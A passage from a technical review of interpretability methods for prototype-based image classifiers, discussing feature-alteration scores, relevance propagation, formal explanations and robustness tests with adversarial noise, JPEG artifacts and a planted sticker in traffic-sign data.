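A similar difficulty appears in the first version, where the median global score was close to zero for all five features. Nauta and colleagues took this to mean that ProtoPNet uses the features about equally and that their five changes were about equally strong. One measurement can't establish both, because each conclusion assumes the other. With plain averages, medians near zero would also be likely for any network, because most training photographs have almost no similarity to lose.

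Research on ordinary image classifiers shows how much the strength of a change can matter. Burgert and colleagues based their case for local shape on the large loss of accuracy when they disrupted it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the shape changes may simply have destroyed more information. They therefore measured the damage without using the networks under test. They described each image by handcrafted measurements of its patterns, and calculated how far apart the categories lay compared with the spread of images within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage done by an alteration is

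damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with warping at similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they depended more on texture than on shape. Matching the damage may not be the only reason for this reversal of the earlier conclusion, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the original shape change, which shuffled square tiles of the image, with a smooth warp.

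Their approach avoids the main weakness of the 0.0002 rule, because a measure that doesn't involve the network can't mask the network's own biases. It would need some adaptation for prototypes, since it measures how well 16 broad categories, each with 50 images, remain distinguishable, whereas a bird prototype may depend on a detail that separates two sparrows.

### One change can affect several features

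The method treats the five features as independent, although Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that denoising may also affect shape. When Burgert and colleagues applied the same type of filter to 800 ImageNet photographs, texture measures fell to about 71% of their original level and shape measures to about 80%. They used a filter strength of 20, while Nauta and colleagues used 10 in the first version and 4 in the revised one, so the effect on the birds was probably smaller. Warping also affects texture. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a warp meant to disrupt shape lowered two texture measures to 81% and 82%.

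Hue and brightness are also linked. A standard formula for converting colour to grey adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Under this formula, pure blue has a brightness of 0.11 and its opposite, yellow, has 0.89. Replacing every hue with its opposite, as in the first version, can therefore make a dark blue wing almost as bright as the white bar across it. Even a network given only greyscale images could react strongly to this "hue" change. Rotating the hues by a smaller angle reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

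White, grey and black have no hue, so the hue change does not affect them. This limits what the test can show about the white pelican that Nauta and colleagues used to introduce prototype ambiguity. They report that the shape of the beak explained this match and that colour was unimportant. The hue and saturation changes could reveal that the network uses the orange of the beak, but neither would alter a pure white neck. Of the three changes that affect colour, only the contrast change would turn the neck grey, and a resulting drop in the similarity score would count as evidence for contrast.

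The five scores also can't be read as shares of the total similarity, because the effects of changing different features don't simply add. For example, a patch might have a squared distance of 0.01 from the prototype and a similarity score of 4.6. If a hue change and a texture change each add 0.03 to the squared distance, each one alone lowers the similarity score by about 1.35. Both together lower it by about 1.9 rather than 2.7, because the score is logarithmic and falls more slowly as the distance grows. Testing every pair of features would reveal such interactions, but it would require ten more altered copies of each photograph.

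Training affects the scores too. Nauta and colleagues trained their network on rotated, sheared, distorted and mirrored copies of the photographs, as Chen and colleagues had done. Training on these copies made the network give the same answer when a bird's outline is slightly bent, but the copies kept the bird's colours unchanged. A low importance for shape may therefore mean that the network has learned to tolerate such distortion, even if it would still respond to a differently shaped beak.

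### No correct answers to compare with

*This looks like what?* recommends controlled changes to the input because they are faithful to the model, unlike descriptions of a prototype written by a separate vision-language model. The drop in similarity is faithful in this sense, since it comes from the same network that makes the classification. Which feature caused the drop is less certain, because saying that a match depends on texture assumes that the alteration changed texture and little else.

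Nauta and colleagues could not check the names directly, because nobody knows in advance what a trained prototype responds to. They relied mainly on examples that seemed reasonable. This standard suits the method poorly, because its most valuable results are the ones that look unreasonable to a person. A researcher could test the method against a known answer by training a prototype network on artificial birds that differ only in colour, or only in plumage pattern. A sound method should then identify that one feature.

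They also used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups without assuming equal variances, to check whether global scores from the training photographs hold for new photographs. In the revised version, they report p-values below "3.5^-11", presumably meaning 3.5 × 10^-11, and take them as evidence that the training and test scores do not differ. But p-values this small are evidence that the scores do differ, because such a large difference would rarely occur by chance if the two means were equal. This is true even if the number is read as printed, since 3.5 to the power of −11 is about one in a million.

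With 2,000 prototypes, the test can detect a difference too small to matter, so the error doesn't prove that the scores fail on new photographs. It would be more useful to know how far each prototype's score shifts between the two sets, and whether a prototype that depends on hue in one set also does in the other.

### Which colour, and what else?

Even a correct importance score for colour doesn't identify which colour matters. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) complain in *LucidPPN* that a statement such as "color is important" leads users to ask which colour, and they designed a network that handles colour separately. For the prototype with the webbed feet, the method establishes that the similarity score falls when the hue changes, but the word "red" comes from a person who looked at the feet. If the patch had also contained green water, the same importance score could have referred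 to the water.

Pixel attribution, which marks the parts of an image that raised a score, could help show whether the feet or the water raised it. Changing the hue of one region at a time would also help, as would trying several new hues instead of one. If the score falls when the feet turn blue but not when they turn orange, the prototype matches a range of warm colours. Nauta and colleagues note that users can add other features and alterations to the method. Each addition requires more computation, because every altered photograph has to go through the network again.

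Such additions don't help with a feature that nobody thinks of testing. The five features come from human vision, so the method finds cases where the network gives unexpected weight to something people already notice. If the score depends on JPEG compression, as it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, none of the five labels would show this. The denoising filter might remove some of the compression artifacts along with the plumage pattern, and the result would then be counted as an effect of texture.

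Nauta and colleagues also tested the alterations only on the network, so their assumption that a person who sees the catbird patch will look for something green is plausible but untested. Burgert and colleagues showed altered pictures to both people and networks, but the task was to name objects. Twenty participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. When the researchers cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, people kept 76% of their original accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with standard training kept only 28%. If people rated how similar a bird patch was to its prototype before and after each alteration, researchers could calculate importance scores for human judgments too and see on which features people and the network disagree.

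## Tracing a similarity score to pixels, features and words

Changing a photograph can show that a feature affects the similarity score, but only if someone thinks to change that feature. Several other methods leave the photograph as it is. Some of them trace the score back through the network and can find a cause nobody was looking for, such as a sticker or a photographer's watermark.

### From the score back to the pixels

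ProtoPNet shows where a match lies by enlarging its 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and highlighting the highest-scoring area. The enlargement doesn't reflect how the backbone computed the scores, so the highlighted area can be vague or in the wrong place. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which uses the network's weights and activations to divide the score among the pixels.

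PRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining a network's output. LRP starts with the output value and passes it backwards one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

For a prototype match, the starting value is the similarity score. PRP assigns all of it to the grid position that best matches the prototype, because ProtoPNet ignores the other 48. It then divides the score among the 128 numbers in the feature vector at that position. If d_c is the squared difference between the patch and the prototype in number c, and e is a small constant, then

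share of number c = [1 / (d_c + e)] / [sum of 1 / (d_k + e) over all numbers k]

The numbers that match most closely receive the most relevance. When e is 0.0001, a number that differs by 0.01 receives about fifty times as much as one that differs by 0.1. LRP then continues through the backbone to the pixels, counting only the contributions that raised the score.

The shares depend only on how much the numbers differ, so a feature absent from both patches can get as large a share as one present in both. In the prototype's own photograph every difference is zero, so all 128 numbers get equal shares. The prototype's map therefore shows which pixels produced the vector as a whole, and gives no extra weight to the properties behind a particular match.

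### Stickers and watermarks

Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on networks that had learned to rely on an artifact. The training set contained images of traffic signs in five categories, and they added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to some or all of the stop signs. In one version they also changed the labels of the altered signs to "speed limit", as an attacker might. They then removed the one or two prototypes that seemed to respond to the square in ProtoPNet's own display, and retrained the final layer. The table shows the percentage of stop signs that each network recognised.

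| Stop signs with a square in training | Test signs | Original network | Suspected prototypes removed | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| All | Without | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Half | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | Without | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| 15%, labelled "speed limit" | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 15%, labelled "speed limit" | Without | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

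When every stop sign in training had a square, the network recognised hardly any ordinary stop signs. Removing the two suspected prototypes seemed to weaken its reliance on the square, but after retraining it again recognised 88.8% of the signs with a square and only 38.2% of those without. The remaining prototypes must therefore have responded to the square too. The network with the false labels gives similar evidence. The results for the middle network are harder to interpret, because it recognised 94.6% of the signs without a square and could have reached 100% on those with a square by relying mostly on the sign itself.

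PRP maps revealed the problem. In the middle network, they assigned relevance to the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, though less for three of them. Two of those three also scored high on random noise, so they had apparently learned nothing specific. In the network with the false labels, the maps showed that almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square, while ProtoPNet's display had linked only one to it.

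Gautam and colleagues also found an artifact they had not planted. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, about 15–20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the ordinary display highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, while the PRP map singled out the watermark's text.

In that case the location almost explains why the patches match. Location helps less when the same pixels have several properties. For the webbed-feet prototype that Nauta and colleagues studied, a PRP map could place the relevance on the feet, but those pixels are both red and webbed.

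In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the highlighted pixels account for the similarity score. They masked up to 2% of each bird photograph, starting with the pixels marked most relevant, and measured how much of the score remained. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, an average of 71% remained when they followed the ordinary display and about 60% when they followed PRP. With a VGG-19 backbone, a simpler gradient method did slightly better than PRP. The improvement was much larger for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree: 95% of the score remained with the ordinary display and 65% with PRP. The researchers had cropped the photographs for ProtoPNet but not for ProtoTree, so an imprecise display could more easily miss the bird in the ProtoTree tests.

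PRP can also correct a display that wrongly suggests a prototype depends on the background. In ProtoTree's own display, 35.4% of the prototypes seemed to show almost nothing but background. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) did. But Xu-Darme and colleagues caution that a network can rely on the bird and still compare it in a way that people do not understand.

### Which part matches which

PRP makes one map for the new photograph and another for the prototype's photograph, but it doesn't show which parts of the two match. If both maps highlight an eye and a wing, a viewer will probably assume that the eyes matched each other and so did the wings. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method for testing this kind of assumption. It divides a similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

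Pairs are necessary because a feature in one image adds to the similarity only through something in the other. Eberle and colleagues study similarities that are dot products. BiLRP first uses LRP to trace each number in the two vectors, or latent dimension, back to the features of its own image. It then combines the maps:

R(i, j) = sum over m of R_m(i) × R′_m(j)

Here R_m(i) is the relevance of feature i in the first image to dimension m, and R′_m(j) is the same for feature j in the second. As a made-up example, suppose the first image has the vector (3, 2) and the second has (2, 1). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and LRP gives these relevances:

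| Feature | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First image, eye | 2 | 0 |
| First image, wing | 1 | 2 |
| Second image, eye | 2 | 0 |
| Second image, branch | 0 | 1 |

The two eyes contribute 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. The wing and the eye contribute 2, the wing and the branch another 2, and the eye and the branch nothing. The total is 8. A single map that added up the pairs for each feature of the first image would give the eye and the wing 4 each, so both would look equally sensible. We need the individual pairs to see that the wing matched an eye and a branch.

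The pair scores add up exactly to the similarity score in networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms. To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the true matches better than three simpler methods.

They then compared photographs by the dot product of their features in VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones. Some matches were what a person would expect, such as the eyes of two birds or the fronts of two aeroplanes. In another pair, a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head. In a third, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the side of one picture, although both pictures showed a large animal.

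No published work appears to apply BiLRP to a part-prototype network. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports its use on models that compare texts, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies it to representations learned without labels. The closest work on prototypes may be *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020), which uses LRP to make one heatmap for the input and another for the prototype but does not pair their features.

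After projection, every prototype comes from a known training photograph, so BiLRP would have the two images it needs. But ProtoPNet's score is not a dot product. The squared distance between a patch z and a prototype p is

d = |z|² + |p|² − 2(z · p)

and only the last term combines features from both images. A researcher would have to decide how to treat the other two terms and the logarithm that turns d into a score. Networks that use cosine similarity are a better fit, because their score is a dot product of vectors with a fixed length.

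The number of pixel pairs is another difficulty. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such photographs have about 2.5 billion pairs. Eberle and colleagues therefore grouped the pixels into small squares. The result still links only two places, so it could show that a white neck in one photograph matched a white neck in the other without showing that whiteness was the reason.

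### Features that matter to both examples

The features in a table of data already have names, which makes it easier to say what two examples share. *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) uses these named features to find "alike parts", which are the features important for classifying both a new example and its nearest prototype. In this method, a prototype is a whole example from the training data.

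The method starts with SHAP, a standard way to divide a prediction among the input features. It squares each feature's SHAP value and divides by the sum of the squares, so each example's results add up to 1. It then multiplies the new example's result by the prototype's, feature by feature, and keeps the features whose product is above average.

Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate this with data on apple quality, where the method selects size, sweetness and ripeness. Applying their formulas to the SHAP values they print gives products of about 0.01 for size, 0.05 for sweetness and 0.23 for ripeness, with an average of 0.04 across all seven features. Size is below that average and should have been dropped, so the example does not quite follow the published method.

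The word "alike" can also mislead, because the method compares how important a feature is, not its value. In one of the paper's diabetes examples, glucose counts as an alike part although the patient's value is 100 and the prototype's is 171. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature can qualify even if it raises the prediction for one example and lowers it for the other. The result shows which features matter to both classifications, not why the model finds the two examples similar.

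Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the method only on six tabular datasets: apple quality, wine quality, Australian rainfall, breast cancer, diabetes and airline passenger satisfaction. Their abstract says the method improves user comprehension, but they leave tests with users to future work, along with images and text. To use the method on bird photographs, researchers would first need features such as "beak length", because a single pixel has no comparable meaning.

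### Descriptions by a second model

A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, could supply the missing names. *This looks like what?* suggests descriptions such as "this is a bird's head with orange and blue coloring", but cautions that they would show only what the vision-language model detects in the patch.

The objection is strong if the second model receives only the picture. Suppose two prototype networks store the same catbird patch, but one relies on its green colour and the other on its speckles. The vision-language model would receive the same input in both cases, so its description could not show which feature each network uses. It would probably mention the green, as a person would, and a user who wrongly guessed that the second network relies on colour might take this as confirmation.

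More information from the prototype network would help. For example, the model could describe what a prototype's twenty strongest matches have in common. If only some of them were green, "speckled" would be a better description. In making its suggestion, the review cites work that turns saliency maps, which mark the important parts of an input, into words. A description of a PRP map would similarly depend on the prototype network's calculation. Either description would still be a hypothesis, which a researcher could check by changing the feature it names.

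### Scores that guarantee a decision

Abductive latent explanations take the similarity scores as given and identify a set of them that guarantees the network's decision. Any image that satisfies the conditions in the explanation must receive the same label.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* uses its toy penguin classifier to show why the highest score may not be enough.

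| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the totals are 47 for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin. If a display showed only the top match, the royal's beak would appear to explain the decision. The second image has the same top match with the same score, but its totals are 137 for the emperor and 115 for the royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor.

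The two highest scores are enough to guarantee the first decision. If the royal's beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, the worst case for the royal penguin is 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crests. The royal still wins 95 to 81. The basic algorithm adds the next-highest score until no other class can win even in the worst case.

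Another version uses each known distance between an individual patch and a prototype to limit many unknown ones. For example, if a patch is 0.1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 1 away from a second, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 away from the second.

In practice the sets are large. ProtoPNet's usual explanation shows about ten prototypes, but for a ProtoPNet trained on the bird photographs, guaranteeing the prediction took an average of 217 scores when it was correct and 352 when it was wrong. Ten scores were enough on average for only one of the seven datasets, a collection of handwritten digits. The version with distances needed an average of 671 patch–prototype pairs for correct bird predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

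In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks with other kinds of similarity score. On the bird photographs, the basic algorithm needed an average of 314 scores for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. A guarantee is easier in PIP-Net because each species depends on only a few prototypes, none of which count against it. The networks also have different numbers of prototypes. ProtoPool's 67 scores are about 30% of its total, while PIP-Net's 18 are about 2%.

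These counts may exaggerate how many scores matter for real photographs. The proof has to cover every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no photograph would produce, such as moderately strong matches to hundreds of unrelated birds at once. Still, a user who sees ten matches generally has no guarantee that those ten alone determine the decision.

A guarantee about scores also doesn't show what the scores mean visually. The names in the penguin example, such as "royal's beak", are only there to help the reader, since the network has just a vector and a score. The sums and the proof would be the same whether the score depended on the beak's colour, its outline or a compression artifact. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* acknowledges that its prototypes have no direct link to human concepts.

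### What each method could find in one match

Suppose a new photograph scores high against the prototype with the red webbed feet. The table compares what each method could contribute, assuming researchers had adapted BiLRP and alike parts to such a network.

| Method | Type of result | Possible finding | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRP | Location | The score comes from the feet, not the water | Does their colour or their shape matter? |
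| BiLRP | Pair of features | The feet match the prototype's feet, not its belly | Which shared property links them? |
| Alike parts | Named property | Foot colour is important to both classifications | Are the two colours similar? |
| Vision-language description | Named property | Both patches show red webbed feet | Does the network use either property? |
| Abductive latent explanation | Sufficient set | This score and 200 others guarantee the species | What does any of the scores represent? |

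## Tests with noise and compression that people barely see

Recolouring a bird or smoothing its plumage changes what a person sees, so it may be reasonable for the similarity score to fall. A stricter test alters the photograph so slightly that it looks the same. If the score still changes a lot, the cause can't be a change the person can see. Hoffmann and colleagues ran two such tests, one with specially computed noise and one with JPEG compression. They used ProtoPNets with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones, trained on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs.

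### A head prototype that matches a stomach

In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to a bird's head. They then picked a different place, such as the stomach, and searched for noise that would raise the prototype's average score there and lower it at the head. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and they added it only to the areas that affected the two scores.

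The researchers used projected gradient descent, a standard way to alter images so that a classifier gives them the wrong label. The program calculates how each colour value affects the objective and shifts that value by 2 levels in the direction that improves the objective. It limits the total change to 8 levels and repeats the process 40 times. In this test, the label stayed correct and only the explanation changed. The head prototype now matched the stomach with a very high score, and in one example the stomach scored higher than the head had before.

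The noise works because many tiny effects add up. Each feature vector depends on thousands of colour values, and the search shifts each one in the direction that moves the vector towards the prototype. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects would cancel out.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified test photographs for each network and tried to move each photograph's five highest-scoring prototypes. They also tested a possible remedy, adversarial training, in which the network learns from photographs that contain harmful noise. The table shows the results for the two backbones, including the networks' accuracy when the noise was meant to change the predicted label instead.

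| Backbone and training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise aimed at the label | Photographs in which a prototype moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

For the success rates of 99.5% and 93.0%, a photograph counted as a success if any one of its five prototypes moved, so the share of individual prototypes that moved could be as low as about 20%. The new location could also be any other part of the grid, not just somewhere as absurd as a stomach. Even so, in nearly every photograph the noise could change at least one of the matches that a user would see first.

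Adversarial training reduced the problem by more than half, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The improvement may look slightly larger than it is, because each network's 200 photographs came from those it classified correctly, and a network that is right only 56% of the time probably gets mainly the easier ones right.

In the experiment, patches with a high similarity score don't look alike to a person, which violates the first half of the two-way condition. The experiment also casts doubt on the second half, that patches that look alike should have a high score, because the noise lowers the score for the bird's head without changing how it looks.

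### Compression that helps to identify the species

The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of specially computed noise. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail in each, which can leave faint block edges and ripples. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed the photographs of those species at a quality setting of 20 out of 100, and left the other photographs unchanged. After training on this mixture, each network classified two versions of the test set, one compressed in the same way and one with no photographs compressed.

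| Backbone | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, nothing compressed | Overall drop (points) | Implied drop on the 100 species (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 35.4 | about 71 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 36.0 | about 72 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 31.5 | about 63 |

The last column follows from the design. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both versions, so the network gave them the same labels both times. The whole loss came from about half of the test set, so the drop on that half must be about twice the overall drop. If ResNet-18 was initially equally accurate on both halves, its accuracy on the compressed species fell from about 80% to about 9%. Even if it had originally labelled all of those photographs correctly, its accuracy on them would have fallen to 29%.

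The networks also did better on the partly compressed test set than ordinary ProtoPNets did on normal photographs. ResNet-18 scored 80.19% compared with 75.75%, and VGG-19 scored 81.08% compared with 76.39%. The artifacts alone can't identify a species, since 100 species share them, but they can halve the number of candidates. An uncompressed photograph of one of those 100 species would then point the network towards the wrong half of the species.

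The similarity scores changed too. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, a prototype matched a compressed test photograph much more strongly than the uncompressed original, although the two pictures look alike. This breaks the second half of the condition. They also plotted the 75 highest scores for one photograph per backbone. Removing the artifacts changed the order of the prototypes, so it did not just lower all the scores in proportion.

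Hoffmann and colleagues describe the artifacts as almost unrecognisable, but they did not test this with participants. A quality setting of 20 is fairly strong compression, so someone comparing the two versions at full size could probably see a difference. They would still see the same bird with the same markings, and would have no reason to expect a very different match.

### Why the displayed prototypes did not reveal the artifact

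A user would have had little chance of discovering the problem from ProtoPNet's display. The prototype came from a compressed training photograph, and the artifacts were visible both in its picture and in the matching patch of the test photograph, but nothing in the display connected them to the score. The user would see two similar bird heads and assume that the heads explained the score.

A better map of the important pixels might not have helped much either. PRP could expose a yellow square or a watermark because each was in a particular place. Compression affects the whole photograph, including the head, so a map could correctly highlight the head without showing whether its shape or the compression artifacts mattered. To find the cause, someone would have to suspect compression and compare scores for two versions of the same picture, but a user normally has only one version.

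Hoffmann and colleagues then trained new networks in which every photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed each time it was used, so compression no longer carried any information about the species. ResNet-18 correctly classified 74.70% of the partly compressed test set and 76.32% of the uncompressed one, and the other two backbones showed similarly small gaps. The highest similarity scores also became much less erratic, but they still changed when the artifacts disappeared. This remedy reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but it requires the developer to know which artifact to add.

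Vision networks may inevitably lose some accuracy on compressed images. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) points out that training on such images makes the networks somewhat more robust but doesn't fully restore their accuracy, because compression removes relevant information.

### Are these tests fair to prototype networks?

One objection is that nearly all deep networks are fragile in this way, so the experiments reveal nothing special about prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to both kinds of noise, but respond that applying them to an interpretability mechanism is new. However, *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) had already described an attack on an earlier prototype network for handwritten digits. In one example, the altered image of a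 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0, but the network still labelled it a 2. The attack allowed changes of up to 0.3, about ten times the limit in the bird experiment if both use a scale from 0 to 1.

The objection is right that ProtoPNet inherits its fragility from its backbone. But unlike an ordinary classifier, ProtoPNet offers closeness in the latent space as an explanation. An explanation that fails while the label stays correct is also harder to notice than a wrong label. The crafted noise is still weak evidence about everyday use, because making it requires full access to the network and it is very unlikely to arise by accident.

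The JPEG experiment is open to a different objection because the researchers made the artifact predict the species. Training rewards a network for using such a clue, so the result doesn't show that a ProtoPNet trained on ordinary photographs would depend on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind a realistic problem, in which the training images for different classes come from different sources. If one hospital supplied most of the scans with tumours and another most of the healthy ones, a difference between their file formats could predict the diagnosis. People would most want the explanation to reveal the clue in that situation, but the explanation in the experiment didn't reveal it.

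The evidence is also limited, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained one network per backbone for each experiment, and their pictures show cases in which the experiment succeeded. They don't report how far the similarity scores fell on average without compression, so the accuracy figures are the stronger part of the JPEG result. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as speckle in ultrasound images, would have similar effects, but they did not test this. They present the work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

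Baniecki and Biecek (2025) extended the argument in *Birds look like cars* by replacing a network's prototypes with unrelated pictures instead of altering the photographs it classifies.

### Does a prototype stay on the same part of the bird?

Later researchers turned these demonstrations into measurements that cover whole test sets. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, defined a stability score based on the part locations marked in the bird photographs. They draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the place where a prototype matches best and list the marked parts inside it, such as the beak or the left eye. They then add random noise to the photograph and make the list again. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the two lists are identical, averaged over all prototypes and over the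 test photographs of each prototype's own species.

ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 60.4% on five backbones, so the list of parts changed in about 40% to 46% of cases. The noise was random, which makes this result more relevant to ordinary use than the stomach experiment. But if the colour values run from 0 to 1, people would easily see the noise, because its standard deviation of 0.2 means a typical change of about 51 levels out of 255.

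Under this score, a box that shifts by a few pixels and no longer includes one eye counts as unstable, even if it still shows the head. A prototype that always matches the background counts as stable, because its list is empty both times. The score measures only the location of the match, so the similarity itself could drop sharply without changing the score.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the similarity directly. For each test photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype and the box that ProtoPNet would display for it. They then searched for noise that would lower the score when added only to pixels outside the box. A user who trusts the box would expect noise there not to affect the score. The noise limit was 0.4, much higher than the 8/255 (about 0.03) that Hoffmann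 and colleagues allowed, but this test doesn't depend on the noise being invisible.

The table shows both groups' results for four networks. The first column covers five backbones and the others only ResNet-34.

| Network | Same bird parts after random noise (Huang and colleagues) | Fall in top score after noise outside the box (Sacha and colleagues) | Accuracy before and after that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
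| ProtoPNet | 54–60% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 55–63% | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 20–29% | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| TesNet | 58–68% | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% |

ProtoTree has by far the lowest stability in the first column, but its top score fell less than ProtoPNet's. A single number for robustness would not show both results, because a prototype can keep a high score while its best match moves to another part of the bird.

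Percentage falls are also hard to compare between networks that calculate similarity differently. ProtoPNet's formula uses a logarithm that is steep at small distances. If the patch's vector moves only about 0.07 further from the prototype, raising the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.03, the score drops from 4.6 to 3.5, which is about the average fall in the table. TesNet uses a product of the two vectors instead, without the logarithm. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this difference explains most of TesNet's advantage, because TesNet did about as well when they removed the special terms from its loss function.

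They also reduced the problem through training. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and the loss penalises differences between the two similarity maps. Together with random masking of the training photographs, this cut ProtoPNet's average fall from 23.7% to 1.7%, while its accuracy before the noise was added stayed at about 76%. This makes the box more trustworthy, but the score could still depend on compression artifacts inside it.

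*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports stability scores 11 to 24 points above those of earlier networks on four backbones. These scores are of the kind Huang and colleagues introduced, which measure where a prototype matches but not why.

### Milder changes, scanners and file formats

A fairer test of everyday robustness would use mild changes that have nothing to do with the species. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) came close to this in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, which compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on birds, cars and two collections of animal photographs. They applied several changes to each test image at once: 12.5% more brightness, contrast and saturation, a small hue shift, 5% noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 90.

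PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both location and score, because its training shows the network two altered versions of the same image and rewards it for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. ProtoPNet, which has no such step, was more sensitive on a set with only ten kinds of animal than on the birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that it relies on simpler features when the task is easier. PIP-Net's ranking of prototypes was not always as stable as its scores, since its five highest scores tend to be so close together that a slight change can alter the order a user sees.

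They made all the changes together, so the effect of compression can't be separated from that of blur or colour. They had also trained every network on images with altered colours and lighting, which the original ProtoPNet training did not include. An ordinary ProtoPNet might therefore be less stable than theirs.

Medical images vary with the scanner used, much as photos vary with the file format. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that networks performed worse on images from a different scanner source in 11 of 14 settings, and the size of the drop depended on the type of scan. The experiments tested general deep networks and measured performance, not similarity to prototypes. The results make it plausible that a prototype's scores would also change between hospitals, but nobody appears to have measured this directly.

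The closest medical evidence on prototypes comes from *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification* (2023), which tested ProtoPNets on images of kidney stones. Changes in hue reduced accuracy most on average, while the networks tolerated moderate changes in brightness and saturation. A camera with a different colour balance could therefore reduce accuracy more than a dimmer lamp, though again the tests didn't measure which prototypes matched.

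*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) tests how different the new prototype is when noise changes the match, using a network that retrieves stored prototypes from a memory. With random noise at a standard deviation of 0.05, the prototype retrieved first was among the clean image's top five only about 20% of the time. Yet at a slightly higher noise level, the top prototypes for the clean and noisy images had a cosine similarity of about 90%. The paper presents this as evidence that the retrieved prototypes keep a similar meaning. The stomach and JPEG experiments are a reason to doubt that, because the paper measured only the vectors.

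### Limiting how far a small change can move the vector

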